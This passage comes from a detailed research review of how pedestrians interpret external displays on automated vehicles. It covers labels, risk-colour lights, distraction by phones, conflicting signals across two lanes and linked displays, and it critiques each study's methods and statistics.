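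A much larger experiment varied only what people were told about the car. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight clips of pedestrians and cars at crosswalks. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers described a random half of the clips as showing self-driving vehicles so they could compare ratings of the same clip under both descriptions. On average, viewers rated the supposedly self-driving cars as slightly less safe and less comfortable for the pedestrian.

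Gill and colleagues expressed this bias as extra time. A self-driving car would have to leave at least 0.4 seconds more between itself and the pedestrian for the average person to feel equally comfortable, and at least 3.7 seconds more for 85% of people to feel that way. The difference between the two figures shows how much people vary. Participants judged other people's crossings on a screen, so the figures describe feelings about self-driving cars and may not predict when someone would step out.

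These results suggest that a label brings out people's existing beliefs about automated cars. Only 45% of respondents to Lyu and colleagues' survey agreed that they would feel safe crossing in front of one, and the researchers suggest that people may have called the label important because they distrusted the car. If so, a pedestrian can sincerely say that a label mattered but still decide whether to cross based on the car's braking. Lamps that mark a car as automated have produced a similar pattern. *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion* (Colley, Hummler and Rukzio, 2022) cites work by Faas and colleagues in which nearly 90% of participants wanted to know whether a car was driving itself. It also cites a later experiment in which such a lamp did not change when people started to cross.

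### Other tests of labels, sensors and unusual cars

In most earlier experiments, identity cues had little effect on the average crossing decision. Dey, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation*, showed 60 people videos of a BMW 3 and a small, futuristic-looking Renault Twizy, and described each car as either manual or automated. People's willingness to cross depended most on whether the car was slowing, and the description made no significant difference at any distance from 45 metres down to 1.5.

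At distances where the car's movement didn't make clear whether it would yield, people had less confidence in the Twizy than in the BMW. This suggests that appearance might matter before braking becomes obvious. But Dey and colleagues note that the cars differed in size and aggressiveness as well as novelty, so the result doesn't show that looking automated puts people off. In the videos by Lyu and colleagues, people could wait a few seconds until it was clear whether the car would yield.

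The evidence on visible sensors conflicts less than Lyu and colleagues suggest. They contrast an earlier paper in which the sensors increased trust and understanding with another in which sensors had no overall effect. The favourable result comes from Colley and colleagues, who showed 59 people online videos of a car with a passenger making a confusing hand gesture. They report positive effects of the sensor in their abstract, but they found no significant main effect of the car's appearance on mental workload, confusion or willingness to cross. Participants said they would cross during the approach in 38% of trials with the sensor and 30% with the conventional car, but this difference was not significant either.

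The other paper, *The effects of explicit intention communication, conspicuous sensors, and pedestrian attitude* (2020), by Ackermans and colleagues, used virtual reality and also found that visible sensors made no difference across the whole sample. But people with a more negative attitude to automated vehicles made more efficient crossing decisions when the sensors were visible. This is surprising, because one might expect a reminder of the technology to make sceptics hesitate. Perhaps sceptics found an obviously automated car easier to deal with than one they were unsure about. Because this effect appeared in only part of the sample, it needs to be replicated before it guides car design.

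*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2021 virtual reality experiment in which people who thought a vehicle was automated were less likely to cross. The experiment had 20 participants, and the researchers did not randomly assign their beliefs, so people who were warier to begin with may have been more inclined to think the car was automated.

### Evidence since 2024

No one seems to have directly repeated the five-exterior experiment in 2025 or 2026, or tested the car it left out, one with only a display. Some newer studies are relevant to parts of the experiment.

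The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) ran the closest experiment, for a project called Hi-Drive. The small cars and buses in it had either a steady light strip showing they were in automated mode, a pulsing light showing they would give way, or no signal. Participants felt safer and started to cross sooner with the pulsing light. That light worked without a text label, so it is less likely that the display in the video experiment depended on its label.

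*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* reports a survey of 153 people that also supports the finding on decision time. 41% of respondents said they would wait for a car without a display to stop completely before crossing, compared with 30% for a car with one. The share who would wait only until the car slowed was 22% in both cases. Respondents were answering about an imagined street, and the gap between stated and measured influence is a reason to give their answers less weight than key presses.

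The finding that a display reduces looking has less support. *eHMI for All* (2026) reports a virtual reality experiment with eye tracking in which pedestrians divided their gaze the same way with and without a display. They looked most at automated vehicles and next most at manually driven ones. Both results could be right, since people can look at a car for less time while giving it the same share of their gaze. But *eHMI for All* reports the gaze percentages without testing them statistically, and its pedestrians had other traffic to watch.

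## More detailed displays and busier pedestrians

In the five-exterior experiment, the display showed one of two icons, and participants only had to watch the car. Displays could carry more detailed messages, and people on real streets are often thinking about something else or looking at a phone. If attention limits how well displays work, both changes should make displays less effective, because a detailed message takes more attention to read and a busy pedestrian has less attention to spare.

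### Adding detail to a yielding signal

*Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020) describes a video experiment in which the car gave more detail as it got closer. The researchers filmed a Toyota Prius with a hidden driver and added lights to the film afterwards. They compared four versions:

- no display
- a turquoise light bar on the bumper that pulsed when the car was yielding
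- the bar plus a light on the windshield that marked the pedestrian's position and moved across the glass as the car approached
- the bar plus a band of light that spread across the windshield and filled it when the car stopped, like a countdown

The windshield was chosen because, in an earlier eye-tracking study, people looked at the bumper of a distant car and shifted to the windshield when the car was about 25 metres away.

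The car approached at 50 km/h. Its bar began to pulse at 60 metres and the car began to brake at 45, so pedestrians had about a second's notice that it would yield. The windshield lit up at 25 metres, and the car stopped at 5. Throughout each video, 24 participants used a slider to rate their willingness to cross from 0 to 100.

All three displays made people more willing to cross than no display did. Adding a marker of the pedestrian's position to the bar increased willingness further at every half-second reading from 5.5 to 1.5 seconds before the car stopped, while adding a countdown did so at only one reading, a second before the stop.

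What the two additions showed explains this difference better than how much they showed, because both used the same glass and came on at the same distance. Pedestrians can already see a car slowing down, and the countdown gave them the same information in a form that was harder to use. Some couldn't tell from how full the windshield was where on the road the car would stop. The position light showed pedestrians that the car had detected them, which they couldn't tell from its braking.

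Even so, 13 of the 25 participants who gave a preference chose the countdown over the position light, and participants rated both additions as more dependable than the bar alone. Anyone who tested these designs only with a questionnaire would have concluded that they were equally good.

The position light's advantage may come partly from expectation. At the braking rate the researchers give, 2.4 metres per second squared, the windshield would light up about 4.1 seconds before the car stopped. But 5.5 seconds before the stop, people were already more willing to cross, even though the car should have looked the same as the one with only a bar. They saw each design in a separate block of videos, after an explanation, so they knew the extra light was coming. The timing is uncertain, because the researchers also say the bar came on about nine seconds before the stop, while steady braking would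 put it at about seven. The block without a display always came first, so practice could also account for some of the displays' advantage over no display.

The road also had only one car and one pedestrian. In a crowd, several position lights would blur together on the glass. Even with one pedestrian, a few participants doubted that the light was tracking them.

### Grading the risk by time to arrival

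Displays can also add information about how risky it is to cross. In *Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), Yang, Sun, Bai and colleagues at the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, China, tested lights that change colour according to how soon a vehicle will arrive. The 24 participants watched rows of cars that never yielded and pressed a key if they would cross in front of the next one. The cars drove at 30 or 36 km/h, with gaps of two to six seconds between them.

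Half of the participants saw rows in which every car had the display, and the other half saw mixed rows in which only half the cars had it. Everyone tried six versions, and the table shows what each one displayed. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the paper's coefficients, that an average participant would cross in a four-second gap at 30 km/h when every car had the display.

| Version | 5.1 s or more | 3.7 to 5.1 s | Under 3.7 s | Chance of crossing |
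|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk only | Green | Dark | Dark | 18% |
| Medium only | Dark | Yellow | Dark | 21% |
| High only | Dark | Dark | Red | 23% |
| Low and medium | Green | Yellow | Dark | 31% |
| Medium and high | Dark | Yellow | Red | 28% |
| All three | Green | Yellow | Red | 15% |

People distinguished most sharply between short and long gaps when the display used all three levels. They were more likely to reject short gaps and accept long ones, which Yang and colleagues count as safer. The version with only a green light did not differ significantly from the three-level version in either group. The other four versions did worse in at least one respect, although the overall evidence that the version affected sensitivity to gaps was weak (p = 0.044 with displays on every car and 0.039 in mixed rows).

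Removing a colour did not help pedestrians, as it should have if extra content were the problem. The two-colour versions still have three states, because a dark display has its own meaning. A pedestrian who has learned the code gets the same information from green, yellow and dark as from green, yellow and red. People made poorer use of the two-colour versions, which suggests that working out what darkness means is harder than reading one more colour. The medium-only version is even worse, because its display is dark both when crossing is safest and when it is most dangerous. Eight participants complained that they couldn't tell whether yellow meant go or wait.

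The green-only version did well while showing the least information. Its light turns off at 5.1 seconds, when pedestrians still have time to change their minds, whereas a red light that comes on at 3.7 seconds may appear after they have already decided.

People still relied on distance with every version of the display. A four-second gap is 33 metres at 30 km/h and 40 metres at 36 km/h. With all three colours, the chance of crossing in that gap rose from 15% at the lower speed to 55% at the higher one, although the cars would arrive equally soon. The 6 km/h difference in speed affected crossing more than any choice of display did.

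### Did the extra colours add to the load?

Throughout the experiment, participants also counted high-pitched tones among more frequent low ones while electrodes recorded their brain activity. About a third of a second after one of the rarer high tones, the brain produces a response called the P300. Because attention is limited, a smaller P300 suggests that the crossing task left less attention for the tones. This method avoids some of the problems with eye tracking, since people can look at a display without taking it in.

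When every car had the display, the six versions did not differ significantly in P300, counting errors or participants' ratings of their awareness of the situation. In mixed rows, one pair of versions differed significantly in P300, which averaged 0.33 with medium and high and 1.47 with all three. The version with fewer colours therefore seemed to take more attention. Participants also made more counting errors with it (5.0 against 1.9), but that difference was not significant. No pair of versions differed significantly in awareness ratings.

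Each group had brain recordings from 11 people, so these null results can't rule out a moderate effect, and the one positive result needs repeating. Yang and colleagues suggest that yellow and red create a sense of urgency. Another possibility is that in a mixed row, a distant car with a dark display looked much like a car without one, although a cyan lamp on the roof marked the automated cars.

Some participants found three colours demanding, perhaps because the lights changed so quickly. In a six-second gap, the green light lasted only 0.9 seconds after the previous car had passed, and the yellow lasted another 1.4 seconds. When all cars had displays, four of the 12 participants ranked the three-colour version first and four ranked it last.

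These comparisons don't show whether the display was better than nothing, because every version had at least one light. In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, Yang, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared rows in which none, half or all of the vehicles had risk displays (*Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*). They found that displays on every vehicle made people more sensitive to gap size than no displays did, without a significant change in workload or awareness. When only half the vehicles had displays, workload was higher and awareness lower than when all did, and people crossed less often in front of the vehicles with displays.

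A row with displays on half its vehicles has half as many signals as a fully equipped row, so it should have been easier if load came from the number of signals. The mixed row probably took more effort because people had to keep switching between reading a light and judging a vehicle by its speed and distance. This matters for any city where equipped and unequipped vehicles will share the roads for years.

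Yang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing external human-machine interfaces for pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions through mental workload analysis* (2026), includes both experiments and also tests risk warnings added to the pedestrian's own view through augmented reality. In a virtual reality experiment, these warnings reduced workload in both mixed and fully equipped rows. Risk warnings therefore don't have to increase workload, though how and where people receive them may matter a great deal.

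### Reading a display with something else in mind

The other way to look for a limit is to keep the display the same and give the pedestrian another task. Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt (2022), in *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, tested this online with 85 people. Each trial began with a series of white dots on a grid, and participants had to remember none, three or six positions. While remembering these, they saw a still picture of a car with an icon on its grille and answered as quickly as possible whether they could cross. Then they had to spot which dot had moved.

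The memory task did not significantly affect how accurately people understood the icons. Average response times fell slightly as people had more to remember, from 2.55 seconds with nothing to remember to 2.44 with three positions and 2.39 with six. An overall test found a difference between the three levels, but none of the comparisons between pairs was significant.

The choice of icon mattered far more. People answered correctly about 97% of the time with egocentric icons, which showed what the pedestrian could do, and 70% to 76% of the time with allocentric icons, which showed what the car was doing. When the icons were for a yielding car, people also responded 0.9 seconds faster to the egocentric one than to the allocentric one.

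The study followed up work at Delft University of Technology that used displays with words. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, Reiff (2020) showed 103 people photographs of a car with messages such as "WALK" or "BRAKING" and gave them a memory task in two-thirds of the trials. They answered faster with the task than without it, and just as consistently. Their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were the same size when they responded with or without the task.

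Reiff concludes that people under load switched to a more efficient way of deciding. They may instead have hurried to get back to rehearsing what they had to remember. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether reading the message made people worse at the memory task, but Weiß and colleagues do not report how well participants did on it.

Weiß and colleagues' conclusion that cognitive load should not be a central concern in display research is too broad for experiments that used still pictures. Someone remembering dots can still give the car their full visual attention, and a car in a photograph does not get closer. The researchers accept that a second visual task might have a different effect. The two experiments do establish fairly well that people can understand a simple word or icon while their memory is busy.

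### Limiting what people can see

A second experiment at Delft restricted vision instead of memory. In the thesis version, *The effect of cognitive load on the effectiveness of external Human-Machine Interfaces*, van Gent (2022) showed 23 people animated traffic scenes in which a yielding car had no display, a white light that flashed twice, or the word "Waiting" with a symbol. In some trials, an eye tracker followed each person's gaze and the screen blurred everything outside a small or large circle around the point they were looking at. The blurring might make text harder to use than a flashing light, because people have to look straight at words to read them.

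Lyu and colleagues cite van Gent's experiment as evidence that people respond equally quickly to light and text. People also responded faster to both than to a car with no display. The blurring slowed people down and led to fewer eye movements, but van Gent found no evidence that it changed how well either signal worked. Van Gent allows that load may have no effect on the signals, or that the experiment may not have raised it enough.

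It is also unclear whether the blurring raised cognitive load. The thesis treats it as a form of load, while the journal article, *Should an external human-machine interface flash or just show text?* (Eisma, van Gent and de Winter, 2023), presents it as a test of peripheral vision, which seems the better description. A narrow window makes a display harder to find, but once people have found it, they see it clearly and have nothing else to think about. The article also reports that people looked at the approaching car for longest when it had no display, which supports the idea that a clear signal can reduce how long people need to look.

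### A pedestrian with a phone

Phones are a more realistic distraction because they occupy the eyes as well as the mind. In *Interaction Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Smartphone Distraction and External Communication*, Lanzer, Koniakowsky and colleagues (2023) had 115 people walk across a virtual street. After 28 seconds of traffic too dense to cross safely, a driverless cab stopped for them. The cabs had either no display or a light strip that showed moving yellow dots while the cab was driving and flashed turquoise when it was stopping. In half of the trials, participants held a virtual phone that showed a new letter every three seconds, and had to say whether it matched the previous one. Three virtual pedestrians also crossed just ahead of them in half of the trials.

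Lanzer and colleagues found that, without the phone, the light strip led people to cross the street faster, feel safer, and find the situation less critical and less mentally demanding. None of these benefits appeared with the phone.

This is the clearest evidence that distraction can cancel out a display's benefits, but it is stronger for some measures than others. For safety and criticality, the phone significantly changed the display's effect. For mental demand and effort, the researchers report that the display had a significant effect without the phone but not with it. However, the difference between those two effects was not significant. The benefit without the phone was also small, at about 0.8 points on a scale of roughly 20.

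People stepped out about a tenth of a second sooner with the display, whether or not they were distracted by the phone. The phone delayed them by a little under 0.4 seconds. Timing started when the cab had stopped, and almost nobody stepped out before then, so the display could save little time. In the five-exterior experiment, people could act while the car was still braking, and the saving was 1.1 seconds.

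People's error rate on the phone task also rose by roughly two percentage points when the display was on, and they spent a slightly larger share of their time looking at traffic. Whether that is bad depends on one's view of phone use at the kerb. A flashing light that gets someone to look up could be serving its purpose, even if they get a letter wrong.

Lanzer and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing benefits. Distracted people may not have noticed the display, or they may have lacked the capacity to process it. Eye-tracking data from 59 participants fit both explanations. People with phones looked at traffic about eight fewer times while they waited, so they had fewer chances to see the light. They also looked for slightly longer when the light was on, which could mean they were struggling to interpret it. A third possibility is that the cab had stopped by the time they looked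 up, so they no longer needed the light.

Pedestrians using a phone could still take cues from other people. They felt safer and reported less mental demand when a group crossed ahead of them, though they spent only about 3% of their time looking at the group. Following other people is familiar and takes little thought, but it can be dangerous because the group may have misjudged the traffic.

### Too much to process, or nothing to gain?

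Detailed displays and distracted pedestrians seem to present different problems. The countdown on the windshield barely improved on the simple bar even though participants had nothing else to do and knew what it meant, which suggests they couldn't use the extra information. The light strip in the virtual street helped the same people when they put the phone away, so its failure when they were using it has more to do with attention. The experiment can't show whether they missed the light or saw it and couldn't take it in.

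Several measurements could separate these explanations if researchers used them together:

| Measurement | Too much to process | Nothing useful in the message | Message not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the display | Frequent or long | Fewer as people learn to ignore it | Almost none |
| Recalling the message straight afterwards | Poor | Good, if they looked | Poor |
| Performance on a second task | Worse with the display | Little change | No change |
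| Crossing decisions with full attention | Better with the display | No better | Better with the display |

Recall is the most obvious gap. A researcher could stop the scene at an unpredictable moment and ask participants what the display was showing and what the car was about to do. Some may have missed the light, some may remember it but not its meaning, and others may have understood it but decided from the braking anyway. Eye tracking can't show whether someone who looked at the light understood it, and decision times can't show whether someone who relied on the braking had also seen the light.

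None of these experiments varied both the detail of the display and how busy the pedestrian was. The Ningbo participants counted tones in every condition, so we can't tell from their results whether three colours would have worked better with full attention. A more informative experiment would test people with and without a phone on three displays: the bar alone, the bar with the position light, and the bar with an equally bright but meaningless moving pattern. If the meaningless pattern led to worse decisions than the bar alone, especially among people with phones, the extra light itself would be taking up attention they needed. If the position light did no better than the pattern even among people without phones, the problem would be the information it conveys.

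## Vehicles in two lanes that all signal at once

Most experiments give pedestrians one display to interpret, or one row of cars with the same kind of light. On a wider road, the cars in one lane may stop while those in the next keep going, with displays lit in both lanes. Even if each display is clear and correct, the pedestrian has to combine them into one decision. Ye and colleagues designed their virtual reality experiment to study this problem.

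Their 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, wore eye-tracking headsets and stood beside a virtual street. Driverless cars passed in a near lane and a far lane at 14.4 km/h, one every four seconds in each lane. The cars in a lane had either no display, an allocentric text ("Braking" or "Driving") or an egocentric text ("Walk" or "Stop"), always in the same colour. Each person made 18 crossings, because the nine combinations of displays across the two lanes were each tested once with only the near lane yielding and once with only the far lane yielding.

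In every scene of the experiment, traffic in one lane yielded and traffic in the other did not. Whenever both lanes had displays, the two lanes therefore showed opposite signals, one for yielding and one for not yielding.

### Faster with displays in one lane, slower with displays in two

Compared with no displays, displays in only one lane shortened the average wait, whichever lane they were in, but displays in both lanes lengthened it. The table compares each combination with the same baseline.

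| Near lane | Far lane | Average wait | Change in wait | Change in gaze at near-lane cars | Change in workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.7 s | | | |
| Egocentric | None | 7.6 s | −35% | −36% | −36% |
| Allocentric | None | 8.9 s | −23% | −32% | −30% |
| None | Egocentric | 9.1 s | −22% | −45% | −17% |
| None | Allocentric | 9.5 s | −19% | −39% | −24% |
| Egocentric | Allocentric | 13.4 s | +15% | +8% | +14% |
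| Egocentric | Egocentric | 13.6 s | +17% | +24% | +16% |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | 14.2 s | +22% | +14% | +10% |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | 15.0 s | +29% | +26% | +14% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's statistical models, in which effects multiply. The gaze model predicts how long people looked at the near-lane cars before crossing. Its coefficients are logarithms, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier. Three coefficients apply when both lanes have allocentric text:

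- allocentric text in the near lane: −0.393, a multiplier of 0.675
- allocentric text in the far lane: −0.493, a multiplier of 0.611
- the interaction between the two: 1.118, a multiplier of 3.059

0.675 × 0.611 × 3.059 = 1.26

With both displays, people therefore looked at the near-lane cars for about 26% longer than they did without displays. Ye and colleagues cite the interaction coefficient as evidence of this increase, but it only measures how far the combined effect departs from the 59% fall that the two separate effects predict. Read alone, the coefficient would mean a threefold rise.

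A note to the table calls the coefficients "standardized", which would rule out this calculation. However, the waiting-time coefficients in the same table closely reproduce the observed averages when used in the same way. For allocentric text in both lanes, they give 15.2 seconds, compared with an observed average of 15.0 seconds.

The increases in gaze of 8% and 14% for mixed messages could be due to chance. The paper gives a standard error of 0.076 for a single display, and the standard error for each combination should be close to that. If so, the increases of 24% and 26% for matching messages are about three standard errors from zero. The increases in waiting time are all more than three standard errors from zero.

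The gaze figures also add little evidence of load beyond the waiting times. With displays in both lanes, people looked at the near-lane cars for longer mainly because they waited longer. With a display only in the far lane, however, the time they spent looking at near-lane cars fell by about twice as much as their waiting time, as their attention moved to the other lane.

The workload ratings are more independent evidence, since people gave them on the NASA questionnaire after each crossing. They show the same reversal, falling with one display and rising with two, although the increases are much smaller than the reductions.

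In the simpler tests of waiting time, Ye and colleagues treat repeated crossings by one person as independent, the same mistake as in the five-exterior experiment. They list 45 observations per combination, but the degrees of freedom imply 90, two from each person. They also compare pairs of conditions without correcting for the number of comparisons. The reversal also appears in the models, which allow for differences between people, so it doesn't depend on these tests.

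### Looking at the other lane

Ye and colleagues count looking at the far lane before crossing as distraction. Without displays, people spent 17% of their time looking at cars on those in the far lane. When only the far lane had text, this share rose to 34% with allocentric messages and 27% with egocentric ones. Of the time people spent looking at near-lane cars, 19% went to the text when it was allocentric and 14% when it was egocentric. This fits the earlier finding that people need an extra step to work out what "Braking" means for them.

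When both lanes had text, the wording mattered less than whether the two lanes' messages matched. People directed 27% of their gaze at the far lane when both lanes used the same kind of message, and 33% to 34% when they used different kinds. With allocentric text in the near lane, egocentric text in the far lane drew more looks than allocentric text did, the reverse of the result with a single display. In a city where several manufacturers each used their own style of message, such mismatches would occur constantly.

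"Distraction" is a questionable name for this behaviour, because the pedestrian is about to walk in front of the far-lane cars too. In Ye and colleagues' analysis of dangerous crossings, people who gave the far-lane cars a larger share of their gaze had more serious conflicts in the near lane. But those who spent a larger share of their display-viewing time on the far lane's displays had fewer serious conflicts in the far lane. Looking ahead therefore seems to increase risk in the near lane and reduce it in the far lane.

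### How the researchers decided who was misled

A pedestrian may see "Walk" on a car in one lane and take it as permission to cross the whole road. Ye and colleagues inferred this from how briefly participants looked and waited, but did not ask them whether it had happened.

They used scenes in which the yielding lane had no display, so nothing could mislead anyone, to calculate the normal range of looking and waiting times in front of the non-yielding lane, after removing extreme values. In scenes where the yielding lane did have a display, they counted a person as misled if both times in front of the non-yielding lane fell below the normal range.

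The table shows the share of the 45 participants who met this definition.

| Yielding lane | Display in the other lane | Misled by "Braking" | Misled by "Walk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | None | 16% | 42% |
| Near | "Driving" | 29% | 4% |
| Near | "Stop" | 31% | 4% |
| Far | None | 11% | 53% |
| Far | "Driving" | 7% | 9% |
| Far | "Stop" | 11% | 47% |

When the signal came from the far lane, egocentric text such as "Walk" misled 36% of people on average, compared with 10% for allocentric text such as "Braking". "Walk" doesn't specify which lane it applies to, while "Braking" is easier to understand as a description of one car.

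Near-lane signals had a less consistent effect. "Walk" misled many people when the far lane had no display but hardly anyone when it had one, whereas "Braking" misled more people when the far lane had a display. Averaged over the three versions, near-lane "Walk" misled fewer people than near-lane "Braking" (17% against 25%), so egocentric text is not always riskier.

The oddest result is that when far-lane cars displayed "Walk", the warning "Driving" on near-lane cars seems to have protected most people, but the warning "Stop" hardly helped. Perhaps people easily mix up two commands in the same style and act on the one they prefer, but the experiment can't test this explanation.

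The definition can also class people as misled when they were only quick. Someone who sees that the far lane is yielding can give all their attention to the near lane, pick a gap and go, so they would have short looking and waiting times without having misunderstood anything. However, the definition does seem to pick out risky crossings, because people classed as misled by the far lane had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane. Stopping the scene and asking people which cars they expected to yield would be a better test.

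Participants rated egocentric messages as more useful and satisfying than allocentric ones. A designer who relied on those ratings would choose egocentric wording, which misled more people when it appeared on a vehicle in the far lane.

### Longer waits and smaller margins

With displays, people crossed with less room to spare on average, which suggests that they did not wait longer out of caution. Without displays, a near-lane car reached the crossing point an average of 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian had left it. This margin fell to 1.7–2.0 seconds with displays in one lane and to 1.2–1.9 seconds with displays in both. It was smallest when the two lanes used different kinds of message.

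Ye and colleagues also modelled the chance of a serious conflict, defined as a margin under 1.5 seconds. In the near lane, allocentric text on its own multiplied the odds by about seven and egocentric text by about four. With displays in both lanes, the odds were 2.7 to 4.7 times those with no displays. The average margins were worse with two displays than with one, but this model doesn't show the same pattern. However, it holds looking, waiting and being misled constant, which excludes some of the ways displays could cause conflicts. Neither analysis suggests that any combination was safer than no displays.

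The 1.5-second threshold is strict for this street. If the cars were about 4.5 metres long, the gap between two of them lasted just under three seconds. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to cross a car's path could then leave a margin of at most 1.4 seconds. Almost anyone who crossed in front of a lane that was not yielding would be counted as having a serious conflict, even if they chose the best moment. The differences between displays still matter, but the term "serious conflict" overstates the danger.

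The sample also limits how far the results apply to other pedestrians. Of the 45 participants, 41 were postgraduates. The paper reports effects of age, but its "older" pedestrians were in their late twenties. Its tables are also inconsistent about whether 10 or 35 participants worked or did research in transport, which matters because this group had more serious conflicts in the near lane. Children and people over 60 might respond very differently to two streams of text.

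### Overload or sensible caution?

Ye and colleagues interpret the longer waits as a sign that combining information from several sources increased cognitive load. But a pedestrian who sees "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the next has a good reason to wait. The cars without displays also behaved differently in the two lanes, and people may have noticed this less often. The share of people misled by "Walk" in the near lane fell from 42% to 4%, which suggests that a second display can prevent this mistake.

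Each extra second of looking at the near-lane cars was also associated with about 6% lower odds of a serious conflict in that lane. Neither the workload ratings nor the waiting times significantly predicted serious conflicts in either lane. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that the extra cognitive demand made dangerous crossings more likely.

Caution can't explain everything, though, because people rated the crossings with two displays as more demanding and had smaller margins after the longer wait. They may have recognised that the signals in the two lanes conflicted, struggled to decide what to do, and then settled for a poor gap. This would be a kind of overload, but one caused by conflicting messages and not simply by the number of displays.

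Separating these explanations requires scenes in which vehicles in both lanes signal and yield. *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) tested such scenes in virtual reality with 40 people at the German Aerospace Center. Automated cars approached from the left and right across a shared space, a low-speed area with few formal rules. Both cars yielded, only one did, or neither did. In some scenes, cars had a cyan light band around the body that glowed steadily while the car drove itself and pulsed when it was yielding. In others, simulated augmented-reality glasses drew each car's path on the ground, with a white line where it would stop.

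When both cars yielded, people decided to cross after an average of 13.9 seconds without signals, 12.7 with the light bands and 11.5 with the augmented-reality markings. The light bands also reduced mental workload. Two displays at once therefore helped people when the displays agreed. The light bands saved 1.2 seconds, which is close to what a single display saves on a single car.

When only one car yielded or neither did, the augmented-reality markings still reduced workload significantly, but the light bands no longer did. Participants with light bands had to check each car and remember which one was pulsing, whereas the markings showed this information on the road in front of them. Conflicting displays did not make the task harder than having no displays, unlike in the two-lane street. This may be because Wilbrink and Oehl put a light on only the first car from each side, while Ye and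 colleagues put text on every car in a continuous stream.

Tests by Virginia Tech suggest that people may not manage to watch two displays at all. In a first study on a test track, described in a review by Tran and colleagues, participants missed light patterns because they were looking back and forth between two cars. *Allusion 2* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2024) reports a second study, which cut the number of patterns from three to two and put the display on the windshield. The displays still did not affect people's willingness to cross. Participants found it hard to focus on them when several vehicles competed for their attention, and mostly watched whichever vehicle was nearest and most in their way. That is a reasonable strategy, but they may miss a display on any other vehicle.

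### One agreed message for the whole road

If conflicting messages are the problem, linking the cars' displays could solve it. The vehicles share information before signalling, so that one car can show the pedestrian whether the whole road is clear.

Tran, Parker and other researchers in Sydney tested the idea with 32 people in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*. Participants walked across a virtual street with one lane in each direction and a mix of automated and human-driven cars. An automated car in the near lane always stopped for them. In the far lane, an automated car stopped, a human-driven car stopped, or no car did.

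Each person crossed three times under each of three conditions:

- **No displays:** Participants had only the cars' movements to go on.
- **Unlinked displays:** A light band on the bumper swept inwards as the car braked. Once the car had stopped, it projected a green zebra crossing onto its own lane, whatever was happening in the other lane.
- **Linked displays:** The stopped car projected a red zebra crossing while the other lane was unsafe, and turned it green when both lanes were safe. Only one car projected a crossing, and an animated Wi-Fi symbol indicated that the cars were connected.

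The researchers intended the red crossing to mean that people could proceed with extra care, not that they had to stay put.

| Measure | No displays | Unlinked | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to start crossing, from when the near car began to slow | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.2 s |
| Collisions in 96 crossings | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Average workload (0–100) | 40.4 | 33.1 | 37.6 |

People felt safer with either kind of display than with none, but no safer with linked displays than with unlinked ones. Only the unlinked displays led to a significantly earlier start or higher trust. Workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.056), though average workload was lowest with the unlinked displays.

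All 29 collisions happened in the far lane, and their number did not differ significantly between conditions. In interviews, participants attributed 13 to misjudging distance or time, which are harder to judge in virtual reality, and ten to assumptions about how vehicles would behave. Only three came from misreading a display. All three involved the unlinked green crossing, which two people thought covered the whole street. This is some evidence that linking can prevent the mistake it was designed to prevent, but three cases are far too few to show that it makes crossing safer.

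The third person made a more worrying mistake. The researchers had told half the participants about linked displays beforehand, and this person assumed that the unlinked cars were connected too. Something similar could happen on real roads if some manufacturers link their displays and others don't. People who learn that a green crossing covers every lane could expect the same from a car whose crossing covers only one.

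### What people made of the red crossing

Much of the trouble came from the design of the message. It combined a zebra crossing, which signals that people can walk, with red, which usually means they should not. About half the participants found the combination confusing or were hesitant because of it, and some refused to cross even the first lane. Seven of the 16 people who had not heard about linked displays crossed as usual, because they saw a crossing and a stopped car. Explaining the system did not remove the confusion. Informed participants rated the cars as slightly harder to understand and predict than uninformed participants did, whichever display they saw.

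The Wi-Fi symbol puzzled 11 of the 16 uninformed participants, and five people thought its spreading waves were an invitation to cross. Others understood that the cars were communicating, but began to doubt this when a car in the far lane drove on. Informed participants had a similar complaint, because they expected a connected car to stop once another had stopped for them. People can distrust a linked display even when it correctly shows that the next lane is dangerous, because they think cars that can share information should also coordinate their driving.

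The design was also deliberately overcautious in one scene. When no vehicle stopped in the far lane, the crossing stayed red even though some gaps there were long enough to use. This imitates a system that falls back on the safest message when its connection is poor. On a busy road, people could face a red crossing for a long time while usable gaps pass, and they might learn to ignore the red signal.

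The researchers acknowledge that these failures count more against this particular design than against linking in general. In a follow-up, *Beyond intent*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) looked for better ways to show that cars are connected. They showed 16 people videos of four designs and asked how connected the cars seemed, from 1 to 7. A light that jumped from car to car scored 5.4, and ripples projected under each car scored 4.3. Car paint that pulsed in unison and light bands that swept in unison scored below 4. Five people suspected that the matching rhythm was a coincidence.

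The jumping light may not work beyond a few cars. One participant pointed out that it would take five seconds to pass along a row of five, which is about as long as many crossing decisions take. The preference for symbols that resemble Wi-Fi signals should also be treated with caution, because the researchers had explained connected vehicles before showing the videos. In the earlier experiment, the same kind of symbol confused most of the group that had received no explanation.

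Half of the 16 participants said that knowing the cars were connected could make them feel safer, and the other half doubted they needed to know. One wanted to know only whether the car had detected him and would yield. Two worried that people would overlook cars outside the network, and one of them suggested marking those cars instead once connected cars became the majority.

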